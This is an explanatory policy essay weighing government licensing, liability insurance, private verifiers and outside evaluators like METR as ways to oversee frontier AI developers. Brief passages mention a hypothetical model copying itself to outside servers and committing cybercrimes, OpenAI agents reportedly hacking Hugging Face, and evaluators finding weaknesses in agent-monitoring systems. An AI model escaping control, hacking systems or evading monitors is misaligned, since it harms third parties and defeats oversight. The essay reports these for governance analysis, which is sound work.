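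Companies might also move to a country with weaker rules. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so governments might compete to attract them by relaxing their requirements. A government can reduce this risk by applying its rules to every model sold in its market, wherever it was trained. A developer that left California for Dubai would still have to pass any required tests to sell to Americans. But this approach does little to control foreign models that anyone can download for free.

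The last objection is that a government could abuse the power to block a model, for example to punish a company that criticised it or to help a competitor. The US government already uses such power without a detailed law. In the summer of 2026 it restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI with few rules and little transparency, according to Nolan. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. Amodei would let the government block a model only for one of his four dangers and after an outside assessment, with safeguards against political favouritism. A right of appeal would help, but judges often defer to officials on national security, and a model might be obsolete by the time the company won its case.

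## The case for using liability and insurance

Supporters of liability and insurance trust insurers more than government officials to work out which precautions are worth their cost, because an insurer that misjudges a risk pays for the accidents that follow, while an agency that sets a bad safety rule does not.

Supporters of this approach want courts to make developers pay for the harm their models do. That cost is large, uncertain and perhaps years away, so managers who expect to change jobs before then can easily ignore it. Insurance turns it into a premium that falls due every year. Because the insurer would pay for most of the accidents, it has its own reason to inspect the developer, advise it, attach conditions to the cover or refuse to sell it any. Insurance probably will not work this way without liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group on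 AI, whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs they cause.

### What an insurer can do

Ben-Shahar and Logue, two law professors, gave the idea its best-known defence in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They describe the insurer's tools in a shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. Besides adjusting each customer's premium as its record changes and requiring safeguards as a condition of cover, an insurer can:

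- coach its customers, as pollution insurers do when they send engineers to examine landfills
- write safety codes that are stricter than the law, as property insurers have done for buildings
- pay for research, such as a laboratory that simulates hurricanes

After a loss, the insurer makes the customer limit the damage, often chooses the contractors who repair it, and runs the legal defence. If the customer lied about its precautions when it applied, the insurer can cancel the policy and pay nothing.

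A regulator who requires sprinklers usually requires them in every building of a certain kind. An insurer can offer a discount for sprinklers and let each owner decide, so the owners who can install them cheaply, or who have the most to lose, will do so. Ben-Shahar and Logue also argue that customers know which precautions they have taken, but insurers know better how much each one reduces the risk. That is plausible for sprinklers, because insurers have seen thousands of fires, but much less plausible for AI models, which their developers understand better than any insurer does.

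### When a company buys a safeguard

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $10 million. A safeguard costing $60,000 a year would halve that chance. The expected harm would fall from $200,000 a year to $100,000, so the safeguard would save society more than it costs. Whether the company buys it depends on how much of that $100,000 the company itself would save. The table assumes that premiums equal insurers' expected losses, with nothing added for overheads or profit.

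| Company | Yearly cost of accidents or premiums without the safeguard | The same cost with the safeguard | Saving | Does it buy the $60,000 safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay the full $10 million | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with $5 million in assets | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Fully insured at a flat premium | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 | No |
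| Fully insured at a risk-based premium | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

The company with $5 million in assets can pay for only half of the damage. A risk-based policy would give it a reason to buy the safeguard, but it would not choose to buy the policy. Full cover would cost it $200,000 a year, or $160,000 for the cover and the safeguard together, while it expects to lose only $100,000 a year if it stays uninsured. The extra money would mostly protect the victims, who would otherwise go without half of their compensation. The company will therefore buy full cover only if a law requires it or an important customer insists. Once it has to insure, it will also buy the safeguard, because doing so cuts its yearly bill by $40,000.

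According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), AI developers can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber insurance. But those customers may not ask whether a developer could compensate third parties it harms.

The example also ignores the future profits that owners lose when their company goes bankrupt. If these are worth more than $1 million, the smaller company has more than $6 million at stake and would buy the safeguard even without insurance. Evans and Gilpatric, economists whose work Trout discusses, found that this wish to survive can make companies very careful when lawsuits are the main threat. A company that is more likely to fail for lack of profit, such as an AI start-up running out of money, spends even less on safety than its limited assets would suggest.

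### When insurance reduces harm

Trout turns this reasoning into a model. In it, companies take too little care even when the law makes them liable, because they may be unable to pay the damages, expect a government rescue, be racing a competitor or be overconfident. This leaves room for insurers to reduce harm. But insurance also creates moral hazard, since a company that is covered for its losses has less reason to be careful. Harm falls only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard.

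On a scale of carefulness where 100 is the ideal, the point beyond which more precaution would cost more than it saved, an uninsured company might score 70. Once insured, it takes less care and drops to 60. If the insurer's inspections and discounts then raise it to 85, insurance has made the public safer. If they raise it only to 65, the insurer has improved the company's conduct, but the public is still less safe than it was without insurance. If the company had scored 100 to begin with, insurance could only have left things as they were or made them worse.

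Abraham and Schwarcz, two scholars of insurance law, argued in 2022 that insurers mostly limit the damage that insurance itself does. In the example, they climb from 60 back towards 70. One reason, as Trout reports it, is that if an insurer spends money on making a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower premium the next year. Abraham and Schwarcz also deny that a deductible is a way to manage insured risk, since it leaves part of the loss uninsured. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size, but he accepts that competition is a problem.

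A liability insurer can also save money by making its customers harder to sue, without preventing any harm. Research that Trout cites found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims focused more on coaching them to avoid lawsuits than on making workplaces fairer. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do something similar by supplying lawyers and requiring symbolic safeguards. An AI company might then produce test reports that help it in court without making its model any less dangerous.

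### Which risks, customers and insurers

Trout expects insurers to do the most good where an accident is rare, costs more than $100 million and hurts people who were not the company's customers. Unlike customers, these people can't respond to harm by leaving the supplier. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The studies of pollution insurance that he cites fit this pattern. Insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made matters worse, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm.

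Other features of AI make the insurers' job harder. Insurers need a fairly stable technology to learn which precautions reduce losses, and a fairly stable legal system to predict what they will owe. They also struggle when criminals adapt to each new defence, or when harm takes decades to appear. Insurers that covered asbestos companies in the 1950s and 1960s faced the lawsuits many years later, when higher premiums could no longer change what those companies had done. AI changes every few months, courts have decided few cases, and some of the worst dangers involve deliberate misuse. Insurers could therefore in theory improve most on the market for the largest AI risks, but those risks are also among the hardest for them to understand.

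Insurers also pay more attention to a few large customers than to many small ones, because an inspection costs much the same whether the policy covers $1 million or $500 million. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. This favours developers over deployers, because an insurer could afford to send engineers to each leading developer but not to every business that uses a chatbot.

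Insurers that specialise in one industry tend to prevent more losses than general insurers, and even Abraham and Schwarcz accept this. Mutual insurers have the best record, according to Trout. An insurer with most of a market to itself has more reason to pay for safety research, because fewer of the benefits go to its rivals.

Risk-based premiums add less than they seem to for companies that can pay their debts. In the table, the uninsured company that can pay $10 million saves as much from the safeguard as the company with a risk-based policy. Trout thought that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion liability, which he took to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He was less sure about Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its IPO, according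 to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. For claims of around $20 billion, an insurer would have to make the leading developers safer by some means other than premiums. For example, an insurer that covers several rivals has no stake in which of them wins the race, so it could demand tests that a developer in a hurry would skip.

Trout's employer sells AI insurance, so it benefits if people accept his argument. But he also gives clear conditions in his model under which insurance makes things worse. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo that favours insurance overall, describes how this could happen at a developer, which might run shallower tests, choose safeguards that are easy to show an insurer, and release riskier models sooner.

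### Evidence from fuel tanks and oil wells

The best evidence that insurers can reduce accidents comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, new US federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to prove they could pay to clean up leaks and compensate anyone harmed. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*, Michigan, Illinois and Indiana responded with state programmes that subsidised the cost. The programmes did not charge owners according to the risk of each tank.

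Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that leaks from underground fuel tanks became more than 20% less frequent when a state closed its programme for funding clean-ups and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. In one state, this prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental damage. Leaks fell because private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace the tanks most likely to leak.

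This compares two kinds of cover, much like the last two rows of the table. It is strong evidence that risk-based pricing works better than flat pricing, but it does not show that insured owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance. Tanks are also far easier to price than AI models, because an insurer can find out a tank's age and construction and learn from thousands of leaks which tanks fail.

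A 2001 Texas law tested insurance for judgment-proof companies by requiring oil and gas drillers to buy private cover for damage beyond what their own assets could pay for. Insurers based each driller's premium on its finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small drillers' environmental record improved substantially and that they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, so some of the benefit came from risky companies shrinking. A similar law for AI might make the industry safer while leaving more of it to the largest developers.

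Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) conclude in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can work where fines after an accident do not, because small companies escape the fines by going bankrupt.

### Fires, cars and factories

Advocates of insurance more often cite older and more famous cases. Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, which made its fires much more costly. According to Trout, fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment. They had good reason to do this because a fireproof house also protects the houses next to it, which benefits an insurer that covers the whole street but not the house's owner.

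In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist go further and credit Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis. They give no figures for fires before and after the insurer was set up. Franklin had also founded a volunteer fire company in 1736, sixteen years before he helped set up the insurer, so the city's firefighting had already begun to improve.

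When electricity brought new dangers, property insurers paid for safety standards and for certifying that equipment met them. The best-known result was Underwriters Laboratories, which began work in Chicago in 1894. Insurers clearly helped create the standards, but nobody in this debate has estimated how many fires the standards prevented. Lawmakers and courts also adopted many of the insurance industry's fire standards, as Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge, so a city that bans uncertified wiring deserves some of the credit for safe wiring.

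Deaths per mile driven on American roads fell by 90% over the 20th century. Trout says insurers contributed to this after the Second World War by paying for crash-safety ratings and lobbying for compulsory airbags. But deaths per mile had already more than halved by 1950. Better roads, seat belts, drink-driving laws and emergency medicine also helped, and airbags became standard because the government required them.

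Trout cites two narrower studies of motorists, which had mixed results. In one, drivers who let an insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount tended to be safer already, and became about 30% safer still once they were monitored. In the other, Cohen and Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance itself makes drivers less careful. Together, the studies suggest that insurers have to monitor customers closely to offset the carelessness that coverage encourages.

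Workers' compensation is the closest of these cases to what advocates want for AI. In the 1910s American states began making employers pay for injuries at work even if they had not been careless, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. Those years also included the Depression, a world war and major changes in machinery, so we can't infer from that figure alone how much the inspectors achieved. The states also changed the law and brought in the insurers at about the same time, so liability alone may have produced some of the improvement.

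There is better evidence for one part of the system, which is basing an employer's premium on its own injury record. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that workplaces became safer when insurers did this, especially at larger firms. Like the fuel tank evidence, this supports risk-based pricing more than insurance in general.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Someone harmed by an AI model usually has to prove negligence, and courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. Trout points out that this gives insurers a reason to bring their worst customers up to the usual standard, but little reason to raise the standard. If an insurer that covers most of an industry funds research that finds a better safeguard, its customers that have not yet adopted the safeguard may all become easier to sue.

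Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it did everything its competitors did, so it gains from any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. An article in Noema argues that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems like wild animals or dynamite, whose owners and users already face this kind of liability. Strict liability also lets insurers spend less effort arguing about fault.

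Geistfeld, a law professor, argues against it on economic grounds in a paper that LexBlog summarises. Many victims already have health insurance. If companies must also insure against the same injuries, people pay for cover twice, the second time through higher prices, and the extra safety may not be worth the extra cost. His objection is strongest for common, modest injuries, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice, and weaker for a disaster whose losses would far exceed what the victims' own policies cover.

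Under strict liability, a victim would still have to prove what caused the harm. If a criminal uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one.

### How far AI companies are liable now

California came close to adopting a stricter rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have made some developers liable for certain catastrophic harms caused by their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) starts its case against relying on liability with this bill. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which instead makes large developers report their risks and safeguards. As Schwarcz and Wolff note, it limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A penalty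 of at most a thousandth of the damage adds almost nothing to a developer's reasons for avoiding a billion-dollar disaster. The limit applies to the state's penalties, and victims can still sue for damages under ordinary law.

Software companies have long used contracts to limit their liability to customers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that manufacturers of physical goods once used similar disclaimers, until American courts rejected them in the 20th century. Software disclaimers have mostly survived, though they do not bind people who never agreed to them.

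The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. But the EU has revised its Product Liability Directive, which now counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised directive into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

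The revised directive imposes strict liability, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. A victim may be able to sue both the company that sells a product and the developer of an AI model inside it.

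The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim against the developer, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its lost income.

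## The case for private overseers supervised by government

Insurers have money at stake but know little about how AI models fail, and government agencies struggle to hire experts who know more. Several proposals would therefore have private bodies, which can pay market salaries, check AI companies. The government would set the goals, license these overseers and remove any that did the job badly.

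Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that private bodies should not set the goals as well. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steamboat boilers, which sometimes exploded and killed passengers. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so engineers could safely settle the details among themselves. People agree less about how large a gap between men and women an AI hiring system should be allowed to produce. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which their proposal would cover.

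### An industry body with legal powers

American stockbrokers already work under a system of this kind. Every brokerage firm must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or ban them. The industry funds its $1.3 billion budget. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can reject or change FINRA's rules and requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. A punished firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Although FINRA is called a self-regulatory organisation, firms cannot leave it and keep trading, which gives it powers that voluntary self-regulation lacks.

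Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes the same arrangement for AI developers:

1. Congress creates a supervising agency and makes every developer above a certain size join the industry's organisation. Size could mean computing power, revenue or research spending.
2. The agency gives that role to the Frontier Model Forum, which most leading developers already belong to.
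3. The Forum sets up a board with a seat for each member company, plus independent directors whom the agency approves.
4. The board writes safety rules. Large changes go through public comment and need the agency's approval. Small ones, such as a new version of a test, take effect at once, but the agency can suspend them.
5. The Forum enforces the rules and charges its members fees to pay for the work.

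For example, if a model scored too high on a test of whether it could help make biological weapons, its developer would have to run further tests before release. If the developer released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

FINRA can impose common standards on more than 3,000 rival firms because Congress gave it that role. Giving the Forum a similar role would remove the antitrust problem that limits it today, and the Forum could then set a minimum testing period for all its members.

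The obvious danger is that the companies would write lenient rules for themselves. FINRA's history includes some failures. Bernie Madoff ran his fraud for years under this kind of self-regulation, and a price-fixing scandal among dealers in 1994 led the SEC to demand more outsiders on governing boards. Thomas expects a dozen AI developers to be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, but concedes that each would have far more influence. Google would have a vote on the rules for its own models, so the number of independent directors on the board would matter a great deal.

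### A market in regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose that private regulators compete for business. The government would require each company to sign a contract with a licensed regulator, which could write detailed rules, monitor the company and fine it. A company could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator. But every regulator would have to achieve the results the government set, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or risk losing its licence.

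Hadfield and Clark apply this to the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In their proposal, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find ways around its safeguards. An expert group licenses companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The group decides what counts as high confidence, and re-examines the licensed companies as methods of attack improve. Because the law guarantees these companies customers, they can raise money to develop better tests.

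A private regulator could hold licences from several countries at once. A developer might then deal with one regulator and sell its product in all those countries, while each country kept its own targets. Countries that disagree about AI would not have to negotiate a common rulebook first.

However, the market needs enough customers. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a given kind of AI. The design therefore suits deployers, such as the thousands of employers that could use AI to screen job applicants, better than it suits the few developers of frontier models. Thomas also doubts that the government could limit itself to setting goals. To check whether a red-teaming company's results were valid, the expert group would need its own tests and would end up repeating the company's work.

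### Licensed verifiers

The non-profit Fathom has turned a narrower version of the idea into legislation. Its "independent verification organisations" would test AI systems but not govern the companies that make them. As Hadfield and Freedman describe it, the government chooses a risk, such as self-harm or biological weapons. A would-be verifier submits a plan showing how it would test for that risk and stay independent, and the government decides whether to license the verifier. Developers then submit their systems to the verifier, which designs and runs the tests. The government can revoke the licence if the plan was misleading, the verifier loses its independence or its methods become obsolete.

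CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), which Fathom paid for, recommends such licences and describes how three legislatures have approached them:

- Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a pilot from July 2027. Companies need not take part, but those that pass can use the result as evidence in court. The law covers AI systems in use, so a retailer could in principle have its chatbot verified.
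- An Ohio bill would make courts presume that a verified company was not liable for harm of the kind the verifier had tested for. To overcome that, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had intentionally done wrong, misled the verifier or hidden a danger it discovered later. The bill was still in committee in August.
- A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would make verification compulsory for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to hire a verifier within a year and again every six months, and show it unredacted documents. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

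CSIS contrasts these with the laws in Illinois and New York, which require outside audits of frontier developers but do not license the auditors.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a bigger reward for developers who volunteer. A private body licensed by the government would audit a developer once a year. If the developer passed, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model could not sue it for damages. Ball compares this to telephone fraud, where the victim cannot sue the phone company. In his view, AI will have as many uses as electricity or the telephone, so no developer could afford to pay for every harm its customers cause.

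The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if one escaped during testing and began defrauding people.

Ball would guard against lenient auditors with a collective penalty. If the government revokes an auditor's licence, every developer it certified loses its protection. A careful developer would therefore have reason to avoid an auditor that also certified careless ones. Thomas replies that Ball also wants small auditors for specialised products, and that an auditor with few clients would put little pressure on any of them. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if that would expose several innocent companies to lawsuits.

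Ball's bargain would make it harder for victims of misuse to win compensation. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital, the hospital would have to show that the developer was at least grossly negligent, whereas ordinary carelessness would otherwise be enough. Liability insurers would also have less reason to ask how developers prevent misuse, because they would rarely have to pay for the damage. Ball suggests that lawmakers could end or weaken the protection above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million. That would leave developers liable for the largest disasters, where deterrence matters most.

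### Who pays the checker?

| Design | Who pays | Who appoints the overseer | Who can punish a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulatory organisation | All large developers, through compulsory fees | The government recognises one organisation for the whole industry | The organisation, through fines, suspensions and bans, with the agency behind it |
| Regulatory market | Each developer, under its own contract | The government licenses several, and the developer chooses one | The private regulator, with powers the government has authorised |
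| Licensed verifiers | Each developer that seeks verification | The government licenses several, and the developer chooses one | In Ohio's bill a developer that fails gains no protection; in the federal draft it can also face fines |
| Ball's exchange | Each developer that volunteers | The government licenses several, and the developer chooses one | The private body, by withdrawing protection from lawsuits |

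In every design except the self-regulatory organisation, developers choose and pay the body that checks them. Gabriel Weil, who favours liability, objects that this would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

Those agencies rate how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the crisis they gave high ratings to many investments built from risky mortgages. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of how these incentives affect ratings. One found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored investments after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the banks. The other found that the ratings of an agency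 paid by borrowers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the first agency probably had more business to lose.

CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a licence. The state bills also bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check or working for them. Hadfield and Clark likewise blame the agencies' failures on the lack of formal oversight, and add that the agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes. But licensing and the threat of losing a licence did not keep pollution auditors honest in the Indian state of Gujarat.

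Since 1996 Gujarat had required its dirtiest factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. The state had to recertify auditors every two years and could decertify any that cheated. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors evidently did not take them all. Duflo and colleagues had independent engineers repeat the measurements and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, many of them just below it.

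Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on an experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system ran for two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
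- Independent engineers visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories under the new one. So the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors.

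A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was lower at factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, which included closing a factory or having its electricity cut off.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They suspect the changes worked best together, since an auditor with a higher fee but no risk of a repeat visit could take the money and keep cheating.

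Who pays a verifier affects whether it has a reason to lie. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $2 million a year and will leave if its model fails. If the government catches the verifier passing a dangerous model, the verifier loses a licence worth $20 million. The verifier can expect to gain by lying as long as the chance of getting caught is below 10%. If a central pool pays the $2 million whatever the result, the verifier gains nothing by lying unless the developer bribes it. Repeat tests also make bribery riskier.

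Congress could amend the federal draft so that developers pay into a fund, an agency assigns the verifiers, and government testers repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests. Repeating only a sample would also partly answer Thomas's complaint about duplicated work. The engineers in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings. A self-regulatory organisation already pools its members' fees, but its members help to run it.

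AI is harder to check than a factory chimney, though. Two engineers who sample the same smoke should get similar numbers, but two competent, honest red teams may disagree about whether a model could help make a weapon. To pay verifiers for accuracy, a government would first need a trustworthy way to measure it. There may also be too few qualified verifiers for random assignment to make much difference.

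The government also has to fund its own work supervising the private overseers. Hadfield and Clark point to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes that the agency's oversight was inadequate.

### What outside evaluators can see today

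METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, avoids part of the rating agencies' problem because it is funded by donations. METR's *Updates* (2026) reports that METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But it needs developers' permission to see non-public information, and they also give it the computing credit it uses for tests.

That permission can come with tight limits. In 2025 METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain one of its downloadable models, gpt-oss-120b, to do dangerous things. METR made 17 recommendations, but it disclosed that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, that OpenAI set guidelines for what the review could cover and that OpenAI had to approve the published summary (METR, 2025).

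Access has since become much wider. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for METR's first Frontier Risk Report. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish, but METR says they had no control over the rest of the text. In March a METR employee reported several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, after spending three weeks attacking them. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks in its offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still make METR redact some sensitive findings.

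The developer decides whether to let evaluators in, what they see and some of what the public learns. Companies have good reasons to be careful about granting access. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with inside access to every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies.

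Evaluators also rely on the developer's own staff to explain what they are looking at. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the work, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (late August 2026).

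On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had shared or with whom.

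The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

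Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the evidence that would settle it is confidential. METR continued to publish work on OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October it released the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses.

The federal draft would give a licensed verifier a legal right to unredacted documents, which developers can now refuse to hand over. But the employees who know what the documents leave out would still depend on the developer for their jobs. Thomas wants strong protection for whistleblowers to counter the power that would be concentrated in a body with only a dozen members. That protection would also help an evaluator only if it covered employees' ordinary conversations with the evaluator, since an employee may not know in advance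 that an answer will expose a problem.

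## Do AI companies keep their voluntary safety promises?

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangerous weaknesses
- share information about risks with governments and with one another
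- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish their models' abilities, limits and safety results
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

The July promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September promises only to models more powerful than the company's own best one. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

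### What the companies disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether companies had kept their promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these cover the promise to protect model weights: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. They looked for evidence in material that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

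The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, earning eight of a possible 48 points, or 17%. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies earned no points. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so this promise never suited them very well, but Meta, which does develop its own models, also earned none.

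These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could guard its weights carefully and still score zero if it published nothing about how it did so. It might have a good reason for that, since a detailed description of its defences would help a thief. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

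A company could also earn points without doing much. Half of the 16 companies had no models that produce audio or images, so they automatically got full points for marking AI-generated content. Without those automatic points, the overall average would be about 47% instead of 53%. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, because the commitment was too vague for them to tell what would break it.

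The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the promises. All 16 published their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a promise, companies report what they did to keep it and whether they changed anything because of it.

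### A missed deadline and a set of grades

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

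Outsiders can check whether companies kept the promise to publish, because it had a deadline. Most of the leading American developers published something in time. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul but had still not published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index gives the French developer Mistral, which also signed, an F for its safety framework and recommends that it publish a full one.

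The index came out in July 2026 and grades nine developers on 37 indicators. Seven experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June, including survey answers from five of the companies. The table shows the overall grades and two of the six subject grades. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for preventing catastrophes such as losing control of its AI.

| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
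|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

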